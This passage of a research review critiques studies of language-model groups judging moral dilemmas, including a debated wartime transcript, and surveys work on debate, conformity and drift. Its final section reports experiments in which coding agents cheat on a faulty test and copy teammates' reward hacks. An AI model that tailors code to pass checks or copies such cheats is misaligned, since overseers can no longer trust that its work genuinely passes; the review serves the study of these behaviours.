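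That answers the charge of reversed findings, but a finding of *no difference* depends more on whether the analysis puts outcomes or rules first. In the invented example, the starting answers give C = 0.30 and N = 0.60 with outcomes first, and C = 0.52 and N = 0.42 with rules first. In the column where outcomes count for more, C rises to 0.45 and N stays at 0.60 with outcomes first. With rules first, the same new answers give C = 0.67 and N = 0.33, so the change looks like both greater attention to outcomes and weaker influence from rules.

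In the table, the person is at first 42 percentage points more likely to carry out a required act than a forbidden one with an equally good outcome. After C rises, the gap falls to 33 points because outcomes decide more of the answers, leaving fewer to the rule. The rule therefore has less influence across all the answers, but not among those that outcomes left open.

Rokosz and colleagues' finding that groups are no less sensitive to norms may therefore hold only for the usual order of the tree. Reanalyzing their data with rules first would test this. Their finding that groups are more sensitive to consequences is safer, since C rises in both versions of the example.

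### A newer criticism

In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) also question the assumptions that C is the same in all four versions of a dilemma and that N is the same for forbidden and required acts.

The stakes differ by design, so that a sacrifice might save five lives in one version and spare people mild discomfort in another, and outcomes are unlikely to settle the answer equally often in both. The rules may also differ in strength, since many deontologists hold that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save. In the dilemmas that Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer discuss, a required act usually overturns a harmful choice already made, as in the rescues above, and respondents may think of the rule less readily in those cases.

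Four proportions are too few to estimate separate values, so the two researchers let participants skip any dilemma they were uncertain about. Each version then has three answers instead of two, which doubles the number of independent proportions to eight. In their earlier work, the model that best balanced fit and simplicity had four values for C and two for N.

For groups, a rise in a single overall C could therefore come mostly from one version. Discussion might make people more willing to sacrifice one person for five without making them more careful about harm that achieves nothing. Greater willingness to sacrifice and greater care about pointless harm would have rather different practical consequences, and the standard model would not reliably distinguish them.

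### The six-model study did not estimate C, N and I

Keshmirian and colleagues also gave the CNI dilemmas to their six models, and wrote that the questionnaire is used to estimate the three parameters. But in the July text they give no estimate of C, N or I for any model, alone or in a group. They compared solo and group ratings for each of the four versions and inferred the mechanism from those. (Wu and Deng did calculate all three for their pairs of agents.)

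A proper estimate would require yes-or-no answers, or a rule for converting ratings into them. The obvious rule, counting any rating above 4 as approval, would discard most of the change in ratings in the main experiment.

When Keshmirian and colleagues pooled the models, the rise was significant only in the version where acting has the better outcome and respects the rule, as in rescuing the patient with the cold. The increase was 0.33 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability of 30% to about 37%. They concluded that discussion had raised C, though only for permissible acts, and had not changed N or I, a pattern similar to that in human groups.

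That conclusion doesn't follow. In the model's equations, approval of a rescue in the mild-cold version can rise because C or N rises or because I falls. If only C had risen, approval of the beneficial poisoning should also have risen, and approval of both acts that do no good on balance should have fallen. The CNI model can't produce a change in one version alone, because approval must drop by the same amount for poisoning and rescue when the act stops doing good on balance. Some of the other ratings may have changed too little to detect, but then the data don't show which parameter was responsible.

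The rise isn't a utilitarian shift in the usual sense either, since stopping a pointless killing breaks no rule.

### Results by model, and signs that point both ways

In the July text, Keshmirian and colleagues describe three of the models in more detail:

- They call GPT-4.1 an "exception handler", because its groups became more utilitarian only when the beneficial act broke a rule. The figure is 0.427 (p = 0.049).
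- They call QwQ a "utility maximizer" and report a boost for beneficial acts that respect the rule, but the figure is −0.363 (p = 0.040).
- They credit Llama 3.3 with the largest utilitarian shift of all, both when the beneficial act breaks a rule and when the rule and the outcome both favor doing nothing. They give one figure for both, −0.868 (p < 0.0001).

A positive number for GPT-4.1 and negative numbers for QwQ and Llama can't all be increases from the solo to the group condition. The team may have subtracted in a different order for some models or described decreases as increases. It's also unclear what a high rating means in the versions where doing nothing has the better outcome, because the models rate how acceptable the character's decision was, and the July text doesn't include what the character decided.

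Keshmirian and colleagues say that Llama groups also came to favor decisions with the worst outcomes, but their example doesn't fit. It is the version in which, by their own definition, acting has the best outcome and breaks no rule. They may have meant the decision not to act, or they may have mixed up two of the versions.

The evidence for GPT-4.1 would be weak even if the signs were clear, because the p-value of 0.049 is only just below the usual threshold and the study compared six models on four versions. The July text gives no CNI figures for Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 or Qwen3, but its conclusion cites Qwen3 as an example of a general willingness to violate norms.

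### Dilemmas based on real events

The largest shift that Keshmirian and colleagues found came from dilemmas that Körner and Deutsch based on historical events. Groups gave higher ratings both to killing for the greater good and to causing lesser harm for it. The combined shift was 2.12 in log-odds, more than three times the shift for personal dilemmas. A shift of that size would raise a probability of 30% to about 78%.

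The reported standard error of 0.29 doesn't match the z-value of 9.23, since 2.12 divided by 0.29 is about 7.3. A standard error of 0.23 would fit, so 0.29 may be a typing error. The result is highly significant with either number. The team mentions that the models followed different patterns but gives no figures for them.

These results suggest that the shift isn't confined to far-fetched trolley dilemmas. They reveal little about its cause, because all the cases analyzed involve harm that serves a greater good. According to the July text, the set includes dilemmas with a utilitarian orientation and dilemmas with a deontological one. If the deontological cases describe people who kept to the rule, ratings of their choices could show whether the groups had only become more lenient in general, as Germar found with people.

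### The Oxford scale results contradict the text

In the July text, Keshmirian and colleagues report these shifts from the solo to the group condition on the two parts of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale:

| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.27 (not significant) | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 (not significant) | 1.43 |
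| Qwen3 | 0.12 (not significant) | −0.43 (not significant) |
| QwQ | −0.77 | 2.61 |

Taken at face value, the figures show that five of the six models became significantly more tolerant of instrumental harm. Three became significantly less impartial, and none became significantly more so. But in the accompanying text, Keshmirian and colleagues report that impartial beneficence rose significantly across all the models together (p < 0.0001), and they don't discuss the increases in instrumental harm.

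The six shifts in impartial beneficence average −1.28, so pooling the models seems unlikely to produce a significant rise. If the table is correct, the sentence is wrong, and discussion made the models more willing to accept harm without making them care more equally about everyone. But the table could be wrong instead, because the researchers might have subtracted the group ratings from the solo ratings or swapped the two column headings. With either mistake, groups would have become more impartial and less tolerant of harm, roughly the opposite of what the table shows. A related chart suggests some confusion about direction, since its title is "Pair → Solo" but its caption describes positive values as stronger endorsement in groups.

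The instrumental-harm column is somewhat easier to believe as printed, because it is consistent with the higher ratings on personal dilemmas. Gemma 3 had the largest increase on both measures. Qwen3 fits less well, since it had the second-largest shift on personal dilemmas but no significant change in instrumental harm.

Some of the shifts are also implausibly large. A shift of −5.36 in log-odds would mean that if Llama 3.3 rated a statement above some level 90% of the time alone, it would do so only about 4% of the time in a group. The scale has nine statements, and when a model gives almost the same rating every time, a change of one or two points can produce a very large shift in log-odds. The direction of a shift is therefore more informative than its size, but the direction is also in doubt.

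Neither reading would show that discussion improved the models' reasoning. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, most of the fifteen models strongly favored impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm when they answered alone. If these six models started from similar positions, the printed table could reflect a drift toward the middle of the scale, with high scores falling and low scores rising. Movement away from the middle would look more like the amplification that Erisken and colleagues reported in their MAEBE groups. The models' solo averages on the two parts of the scale would help distinguish these two patterns.

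### The revised profiles

On the later poster, Keshmirian and colleagues give a new profile for each model. They include no Oxford scale table and, again, no estimates of C, N or I. Several of the profiles conflict with their own published figures:

| Model | Profile on the poster | Other results for the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Utilitarian only when the act stays within moral norms | Largest rise on personal dilemmas (1.65) and in instrumental harm (3.35) |
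| GPT-4.1 | More focused on outcomes and beneficence | Impartial beneficence fell by 1.15 in the July text |
| Llama 3.3 | Favors the overall good even when this breaks norms | Instrumental harm rose by 1.63, but impartial beneficence fell by 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | Largely unaffected outside personal dilemmas | Fell by 1.23 on action dilemmas, rose by 0.85 on omissions and by 1.43 in instrumental harm |
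| Qwen3 and QwQ | Readier to endorse acting when it brings benefits | Both rose by 1.59 on action dilemmas, though one of these figures may be a copying mistake |

Gemma 3's profile is the hardest to accept, because a model that is utilitarian only within moral norms shouldn't have the largest shift on dilemmas about directly harming somebody. The description of GPT-4.1 would make sense if the signs in the July table were reversed. The team may therefore have found and corrected such an error, but the poster has no figures to confirm it.

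In the final abstract, Keshmirian and colleagues still list reduced sensitivity to norms and enhanced impartiality as examples of how the models differ from people, but the published figures establish neither. Researchers could settle much of this without new conversations by fitting the CNI model to the existing ratings, with a stated cutoff for approval, and checking the direction of the Oxford results. Until they do, claims that a particular model follows a particular mechanism should carry little weight.

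## What the models say to one another

The arguments that models write alongside their ratings may help explain why the ratings shift in groups. Keshmirian and colleagues ran automated text analyses on the arguments from the solo and group conditions, and printed one discussion in full. In it, two agents discuss the parent in wartime who must choose which of two children an enemy doctor will kill. The researchers don't name the model behind the agents.

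### A parent forced to choose

The table lists what each message adds to the ones before it. "Nothing new" marks a message that only praises the partner or the discussion and restates earlier points.

| Message | Agent | Score | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Choosing makes the parent complicit; refusing condemns both children; the parent is under duress |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Lasting trauma for the parent and the surviving child |
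| 3 | 1 | 4 | Nothing new |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | The choice as an act of "moral resilience" |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | The possibility of growth after the trauma, in passing |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | Traditional moral frameworks may not apply |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | Nothing new |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | Growth again, now as a reason for a higher score |
| 9 | 1 | 6 | Nothing new |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | "Personal" growth becomes "collective" growth |
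| 11 | 1 | 6 | Nothing new |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | Nothing new; nearly a copy of message 10 |
| Private | 1 | 7 | Nothing new |
| Private | 2 | 6 | Nothing new |

Neither agent ever challenges a point the other has made. The only thing they question is whether the score is high enough.

About halfway through, the agents also run out of things to say. In message 6, Agent 2 writes as though the discussion were ending, but the software prompts the agents for six more messages. If the discussion had stopped as soon as they gave the same score, the result would have been 5. During the extra rounds, the agents raised their public score by one point, and one agent raised its private score by another point.

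### Do the reasons support the higher scores?

In the first message, Agent 1 gives a score of 2 and notes the two most important considerations, that choosing one child might save the other and that the enemy has forced the choice on the parent. The agents therefore had every outcome-based reason for a 6 from the start. An agent can give a consideration more weight on reflection, but neither agent explains why saving a child should count for more in message 8 than in message 1.

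The later additions are weaker. Trauma first appears as a harm caused by choosing, so it should lower the score if it has any effect. Losing both children would presumably be worse for the parent, but neither agent makes that comparison. In message 4, Agent 2 describes the trauma as something people can heal from, and by message 8 it has become an opportunity for growth that supports a higher score, though neither agent has introduced any new fact about the family.

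The agents also repeatedly cite a case's complexity as a reason for a higher score. Agent 1 writes in message 3 that its score of 2 "may have underrepresented the complexity" of the case, and Agent 2 later writes that a 5 might underestimate it too. The agents treat the scale as if it measured how difficult the dilemma is, but a complicated case can deserve a low score as easily as a high one.

A rating of 6 may well be defensible, but the agents give little of the argument for it. They come close to the best argument for a high score when they write about minimizing harm, but they never say that the chosen child would die even if the parent refused. They also don't discuss how the parent should choose fairly between the children, or whether the family could use the 24 hours to escape.

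### Excusing the parent and approving of the choice

Much of the discussion concerns how we should regard the parent, which is a different question from whether the choice was acceptable. We excuse someone when we think they did wrong but deserve little or no blame, whereas approving of an act means thinking it was permissible, or even right. For example, a witness who lies in court because a gang has threatened her children has arguably done wrong, but few people would blame her much.

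Duress is mostly a reason to excuse a person for a choice, not to approve of the choice. In message 2, Agent 2 writes that any decision here calls for "empathy and understanding rather than strict moral judgment", which is a sensible attitude toward a terrified parent. Agent 1 then cites that attitude as a reason to raise its score for the decision. Over the following messages, sympathy for the parent becomes a standard reason for rating the choice higher. The agents move from excusing the parent to approving of the choice, apparently without acknowledging the shift.

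In fairness to the models, the enemy's ultimatum puts the parent under terrible pressure, which can help excuse the choice, and removes every option in which both children live, which can help justify it. The question is also somewhat confusing because it asks how acceptable the *decision* was, and people often judge a decision partly by the state of mind of the person making it.

Still, the agents don't withdraw their objection to the act. Eight of the twelve public messages, including the last five, mention a violation of fundamental human rights. Agent 1 also mentions one in the private message where it first states firmly that 6 is the accurate score and then gives a 7, which means "completely acceptable" on this scale. It is hard to see what the 7 means, unless Agent 1 is using it to express how fully it sympathizes with the parent.

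If the same slide is common in other discussions, part of the apparent utilitarian shift would be agents blaming the character less while disapproving of the act as much as before. Asking separately how wrong the act was and how much blame the person deserves would show whether this happens. The Reddit debates that Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran don't settle this, because their models judged who was at fault, and a lenient verdict on a person is compatible with thinking the act was wrong.

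This dilemma probably makes the slide more likely than most of the others do, since few of them involve such extreme coercion. The doctor with the infectious patient, for example, has a hard choice, but nobody is threatening him.

### Small steps, always upward

Consecutive scores in the conversation never differ by more than one point. This may matter because models resist large changes more than small ones. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with a seven-point scale running from one option to the other. They then reminded each model of its answer and presented an argument for a different position. The models' average answer moved 30–50% of the distance toward that position when it was one or two points away, but only 7–24% when it was four or more points away.

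At those rates, a single argument for a 6 would have moved Agent 1 up from 2 by between 0.3 and 1 point. In the actual conversation, Agent 1 reached 6 by its fifth message. A series of small steps may therefore move a model further than a single argument would.

But a tendency to accept nearby views doesn't explain the direction of the shift. If Agent 1 had only moved toward its partner's 3, it would have ended up between 2 and 3. Instead, it went past 3 to 4, and Agent 2 then went past that to 5.

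An agent's stated reasons also may not be the cause of its new score. *Who Convinced Whom* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open models on questions about knowledge, safety and moral values. Three copies of a model answered each question, read one another's answers and answered again. In the second round, the researchers forced some copies to answer before they had written any reasons. Among copies that changed their answers in debate, the forced answer already matched the eventual one in 48.5–65.4% of cases, depending on the model. When copies reconsidered without seeing the others' answers, the match was only 12.6–35.4%.

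So a model that changes its answer in a debate has often settled on the new one before it writes any justification. The reasons it reads seem to influence its answer more than the reasons it writes. On questions about values, Batra and colleagues attributed 66–70% of a message's influence to its reasoning and the rest to its stated answer. Some of the reasoning's share may still come from the answer, because an argument usually reveals which option it favors even without the stated answer. If the same holds for the wartime dilemma, "moral resilience" in message 4 better explains why Agent 1 then went to 5 than why Agent 2 did.

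One selected conversation can't prove that any of this is typical, and the public score in this one rose four points, while the average shift on personal dilemmas was roughly a quarter of a point. Someone could check the other transcripts by marking the new considerations in each message and testing whether scores rise more after new considerations than after repeated ones.

### Harm framing and concreteness

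Research on people has linked a focus on harm, concrete language and emotionality to how deontological or utilitarian their arguments are. Keshmirian and colleagues used automated tools to look for the same links across the models' arguments.

For harm, they used MoralBERT, a set of language models trained to detect moral values in text (Saitis, Kalimeri and co-authors, 2024). The training data were posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook that people had labeled by the moral concerns expressed in them. The harm classifier estimates the probability that an argument frames the matter in terms of harm.

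Arguments that scored higher on harm framing tended to come with lower acceptability ratings. The correlation was −0.19 for solo arguments and −0.16 for both pairs and triads. All three correlations are statistically significant, but harm framing accounts for only about 3–4% of the variation in ratings. Keshmirian's team suggests that such arguments may focus on the person being sacrificed.

This could explain the utilitarian shift only if arguments in groups also contained less harm framing, and the July text doesn't report whether they did. If harm framing causes lower ratings, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, groups would need a large reduction in harm framing, about one standard deviation, to raise the average rating by a quarter of a point.

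The measure also fits these dilemmas poorly because both sides argue about harm. An argument for giving up one child may dwell on the deaths of two, and an argument against it may dwell on the death of the child the parent selects. A general harm score doesn't distinguish between these. The classifiers also may not work well on long essays by language models. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) notes that they tend to perform worse even when applied to a different social media data set.

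The researchers measured the concreteness of each argument using a published list of about 40,000 English words, which people had rated from 1 for the most abstract, such as "freedom", to 5 for the most concrete, such as "rock". They scored each argument by averaging the ratings of its words, about 78% of which were on the list. Concreteness had almost no correlation with acceptability (0.08 for solo arguments, −0.03 for pairs and −0.04 for triads).

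The arguments hardly differed in concreteness, though. Nearly all the averages lay between 2.0 and 2.55, in both solo and group conditions, so concreteness is unlikely to explain the shift. Concrete language may still affect models, but the experiment contained too little of it to tell. To test this, researchers would have to instruct some agents to describe the victim vividly and others to stay abstract.

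### Are the agents receptive to each other?

Keshmirian and colleagues expected agents in a discussion to use more of the language that makes people seem open to opposing views, such as hedges, positive emotion words and pronouns like "I" and "you". They counted these features with a software package developed for human conversation.

The agents used most of these less often in discussions than in solo arguments. They also used fewer negations and fewer words that signal reasoning, both of which past research links to seeming *less* receptive. The team concludes that the discussions were generally more impoverished than the solo arguments, and finds it odd that the agents changed their ratings so readily when their partners sounded unreceptive.

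This is surprising because the agents in the wartime transcript are very agreeable. The mismatch may come from the tool. The two agents praise each other in the third person, as in "Agent_2's thoughtful expansion", and never write "you". A solo argument may well contain "you" because many of the dilemmas are addressed to the reader. Message length might also matter. If discussion messages are shorter than solo arguments and the counts weren't adjusted for this, nearly every feature would be rarer in the discussions, whatever it indicated. The July text doesn't mention such an adjustment.

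### Disgust, fear and approval

The team labeled emotions with two existing classifiers. Hartmann's has labels for six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) plus neutral. Lowe's has 27 categories plus neutral and was trained on GoEmotions, Google's collection of labeled Reddit comments. The table shows how often each label scored highest.

| Classifier | Label | Solo arguments | Group arguments |
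|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann | Disgust | 39% | 19% |
| Hartmann | Neutral | 37% | 51% |
| Hartmann | Fear | 20% | 24% |
| Lowe | Neutral | 82% | 62% |
| Lowe | Approval | 12% | 33% |
| Lowe | Disapproval | 4% | 1% |

These are the largest differences in any of the text analyses, but they are easy to misread. An emotion classifier labels a text based on which words tend to appear in texts that people gave each label. It would return "disgust" for the same sentence in a novel, a police report or a model's answer, and might do so even for a calm description of a doctor's gruesome experiments. The label describes the text and isn't evidence that its source felt anything. The fall in disgust therefore can't show that discussion relieves stress in models, as it does in people according to one account.

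The two classifiers also label the same arguments differently: one labels 37% of the solo arguments neutral and the other 82%. Neutral labels become more common in groups under one classifier and less common under the other. Disgust fell by 20 percentage points in groups, while neutral rose by 14 and fear by only 4, so most of the lost disgust seems to have become neutral. Keshmirian and colleagues say this in one part of their later poster, but elsewhere on it they describe the change as a move from disgust-related to fear-oriented expressions.

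The rise in approval may reflect approval of the partner's last message rather than of the harmful act. Every reply in the wartime transcript begins by complimenting the partner or the discussion, while a model arguing alone has no partner to compliment. Both classifiers can also process only about 400 words at a time, and several messages in that transcript are longer. If the software cut off the rest, the labels would depend heavily on the openings, where the compliments are.

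The drop in disgust may similarly come from a general habit of answering others politely, as a study by Xu, Zhu and colleagues suggests. They had four models, including versions of Gemma and Llama, continue or reply to social media posts about climate change. The models consistently toned down negative emotion, often to neutral or positive. The study compared their text with text by people, so it doesn't show that models are more neutral in replies than in their own solo writing.

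Ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not change in groups. If approval labels rose and disgust labels fell as much in arguments about those dilemmas as in arguments about personal ones, neither change could explain the shift in personal dilemmas. The published figures combine the arguments about both kinds, but the team could easily separate them.

### Do predictors from people fail in models?

In the July text, Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the features associated with utilitarian judgment in people do not explain the shift in models. They acknowledge that the automated tools may be at fault, but think it more likely that models respond to different features of an argument.

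The analyses are too incomplete to favor that second reading. A feature explains the shift only if it changes between solo and group arguments and the ratings follow it. For harm framing, the team reports how it relates to ratings but not whether it changed. For emotion and receptiveness, they report the change but not the relation to ratings. Only concreteness has both analyses, and it fairly clearly doesn't explain the shift. Harm framing's relation to ratings is even in the direction one would expect from people, though weak. The poster also fits poorly with the conclusion, since it presents the change in emotional language as an "affective signature" of the shift.

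None of these tools measures the quality of an argument, so evidence that groups reason better has to come from the transcripts. The one printed transcript provides little, because the scores rose without the arguments improving. Groups also used reasoning words less often, which is further evidence against better reasoning unless the difference is only due to length.

The evidence for norm relaxation is slightly stronger. Agent 2 comes close to stating it outright by remarking that traditional moral frameworks may not apply, and the agents keep mentioning human rights while giving them less and less weight in the score. However, the score stayed at 5 in the message with that remark, and sympathy for the parent could have produced the same pattern without changing how the agents viewed the rule.

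The transcript best fits the explanation that the shift is an artifact of the conversation. The agents compliment each other, repeat themselves because the software asks for more, and treat each agreed score as a base for the next increase. The same behavior could lower a score just as easily, so it doesn't explain why scores so often rise in discussions of direct harm. In this discussion, Agent 2 set the direction by answering a 2 with a 3. Researchers could replace that reply with one that argues for a 1 and let the conversation continue. If the agents then moved to the bottom of the scale, the direction would depend on the first reply, and researchers would need to explain why that reply is usually more permissive. If the scores rose again, something in the model or the dilemma must favor the higher score.

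## Conformity and drift in model discussions outside ethics

When two copies of a model move from a 2 to a 5 on the doctor's case, nobody can check whether the 5 is better, but a math problem has a correct answer. If discussion improves reasoning, more of the agents' answers should end up right. If the agents only follow one another, they should agree more without being right more often. Tasks with correct answers can't settle the right verdict on the doctor, but they show fairly directly how models respond to one another's messages.

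### Ten copies and two controls

In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna had groups of ten copies of a small model answer hard questions over three rounds. In the debate condition, each copy saw the other nine copies' answers and short reasons before it revised its own. In one control, each copy revised its answer without seeing the other copies' answers. In a second control, it saw reasons that copies had written about unrelated problems. The most common answer in the last round counted as the group's answer. The table gives the percentage of questions groups answered correctly.

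| Model and test | Debate | Unrelated reasons | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, math | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1, math | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Ministral 3, math | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5, multiple choice | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1, multiple choice | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |
| Ministral 3, multiple choice | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Debate never had the best result, though its shortfalls with Llama were not statistically significant. The worst result, Ministral's on math, is also the least trustworthy, because the software cut off long answers. In a follow-up, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that such cutoffs explained much of this model's apparent collapse in debates.

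After debating the multiple-choice questions, 90% of Qwen copies on average gave their group's most common answer, compared with 82% after revising alone, but the groups were right less often. Agreement rose even though the prompt warned that the other agents might be wrong. The prompt in the moral study by Keshmirian and colleagues made consensus the goal, so conformity could easily be stronger there.

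In the same debates, Qwen copies gave up 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna interpret this as a net benefit to individual copies. But about 60% of the answers were right, so out of 100 answers, roughly 7.7 would go from right to wrong and 7.6 from wrong to right, which is almost no net change.

The control with unrelated reasons would also be useful for moral dilemmas. Researchers could have a copy of the model read a discussion of a different dilemma and then reconsider the doctor's case. If its rating rose as much as it does after a discussion of the doctor's case, the arguments about the doctor would not be the cause.

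### Why conformity alone has no direction

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical reason to expect gains and losses to cancel. They treat an agent's belief as something like an urn of colored balls, with one color for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then adds a ball of the matching color for each answer the group gave.

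Suppose five copies each start with an urn holding three red balls for "acceptable" and seven blue ones for "unacceptable". On average, 1.5 of their five answers will be red. After all five answers are added to each urn, it holds an average of 4.5 red balls out of 15, which is still 30%, and the same calculation works for every later round. A single discussion may drift a long way toward red or blue because early answers influence later ones, but the share of red averaged over many discussions stays at 30%. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale.

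The proof assumes that every answer has equal influence, whatever its content. Real models may not behave that way, but when Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round.

They also found that discussion can undo the benefit of voting. On arithmetic problems, a single copy of Qwen2.5 was right 81% of the time, and a majority vote among five separate answers was right 99% of the time. When five copies debated for two rounds before voting, the majority was right only 76% of the time. Voting tends to cancel out mistakes that the copies make separately, but not those they adopt from one another.

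For moral ratings, the urn model predicts that discussion will make copies agree without changing their average rating. The rise in ratings on personal dilemmas therefore needs an additional cause that makes upward moves more likely or more lasting than downward ones.

Choi and colleagues deliberately created such an asymmetry. Whenever an agent gave the correct answer, their software kept that answer for the rest of the debate, while wrong answers could still change. In five-round debates on formal logic, accuracy rose from 50% to 68%. This shows how an asymmetry turns changes with no overall direction into a steady drift, though the method is impractical because it requires knowing the answers in advance. A similar asymmetry may have kept the higher scores in place in the wartime discussion, where no score was lower than the one before.

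Differences in confidence can also create an asymmetry. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that beliefs drift toward the truth if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be correct. By the same logic, ratings would drift upward if models sounded more confident when defending the sacrifice than when defending the rule. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

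### Debate sometimes makes answers worse

Some experiments do find that discussion shifts models' answers in one direction, though not always toward the truth. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, some with copies of one model and some mixed. They compared each group's majority answer before and after two rounds of debate.

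On commonsense questions, accuracy fell in all ten combinations of models, by between 0.8 and 8 percentage points. On school math problems, it rose in six and fell in four. Part of the fall may come from losing the benefit of voting. But individual answers also got worse, because agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

The difference between tasks may come from how easy it is to defend a wrong answer. One of the commonsense questions asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". An agent can make a decent case for any of these, whereas a mistake in arithmetic is easier to expose. Moral dilemmas are more like the commonsense questions in this respect, which is a reason to expect discussion to change ratings without improving them.

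Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent in the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not significantly reduce the harmful changes. Telling models to care about getting a moral question right may not help much either.

Debate can still help. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate gave one small Qwen model almost no advantage over voting but gave a newer one a lasting advantage. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, compared five debate methods with a single model that reasons step by step. No method was significantly better in more than 20% of 36 comparisons, but all five improved when the agents ran on different models. Discussion between copies of one model, the setting in which the utilitarian shift appears, therefore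 seems a particularly unpromising way to improve reasoning.

### Newer models still conform, within limits

Most of the models in these debates are small or fairly old. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. Their experiment adapts one by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing actors give the same wrong answer.

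The models filled a blank in each of ten sentences. The researchers asked each question 100 times to measure how often a model chose each word. Then, for a pair of words, they told the model that other participants had all chosen the one it had chosen less often, and asked again.

All six models conformed. With ten fictional participants, the less-favored word gained an average of 49 percentage points if the model sometimes produced that word unprompted. The gain was 30 points for a word the model had never produced but that was close in meaning to its favorite, and zero for a word with a quite different meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 conformed least to words it already used, with a gain of 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash conformed most, with a gain of 73.

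This fits Wang and Koch's finding that models move more readily toward nearby positions on moral dilemmas than toward distant ones. It doesn't explain why moral ratings go up, because the researchers always chose which word the fictional majority favored.

### Separating conformity from a shared lean

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured conformity and bias separately. They simulated groups of agents, typically 50 copies of one model, choosing between two opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the other agents' current opinions and chose which of the two opinions to support. The agents gave no arguments, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree.

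Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fit most of the choices well:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P(m) is the probability that the agent chooses the first opinion. The group's current balance, m, runs from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to 1 when everyone holds the first. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their lean toward one opinion. The function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1.

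Suppose β is 2 and the agents have no lean, so h is 0. If 60% of the group holds the first opinion, m is 0.2 and the next agent chooses that opinion with a probability of 0.69. If only 40% hold it, the probability is 0.31. Conformity strengthens whichever opinion is ahead and favors neither. With a lean of h = 0.1, the next agent chooses the first opinion with a probability of 0.60 even when the group is evenly split.

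Whether conformity or drift was stronger depended on the topic and the size of the starting majority. Groups of Gemma 3 always ended up favoring renewable energy, even when nearly everyone started out favoring fossil fuels. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, evenly split groups consistently moved toward self-identification, but when 90% of members started out favoring biological sex, nearly all groups stayed there.

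This makes the utilitarian shift harder to explain. On personal dilemmas, copies start out against the harmful act, so conformity should keep them there. A shared lean could move them only if it favored the act strongly enough to overcome that starting majority, and it would have to be absent from their solo ratings.

Flint and colleagues found that groups of language models can settle on choices that the models' individual preferences don't predict. They paired copies of a model at random and had each copy choose one of two words, with points for matching. Each copy could see its own recent results. When choosing alone, Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his" when choosing alone, but groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on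 "his".

Interaction also strengthened some preferences and created others where the individual agents had none. The direction of these preferences must come from how a model responds to the record of earlier rounds. For instance, it may give up one word more readily than the other after a failed match. The agents had no arguments to consider, so the same may not happen with moral ratings, but a model's first answer doesn't always predict what a group of its copies will settle on.

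### Copying a teammate's cheating

The closest evidence that rule-breaking can spread between agents comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents were not allowed to tailor their code to the tests, and were supposed to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task honestly.

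Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

Vaid then changed one detail at a time. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, even with no example to copy. The agents may have treated acceptance as permission. But they also copied many cheats marked as rejected, perhaps because the cheats showed them code that worked.

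Another variation presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt instead of a teammate's work, which is similar to showing a model a transcript and telling it that a partner's messages are its own notes. In this version, 72 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's work. Having a partner made some difference, but most of the effect came from seeing the cheat.

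Cheating did not increase when a cheater recommended its method in the team chat, but it fell from 54 to 18 out of 84 when an honest agent posted a warning there. In that comparison, arguments in the chat discouraged cheating on balance, even though the cheaters' example encouraged it.

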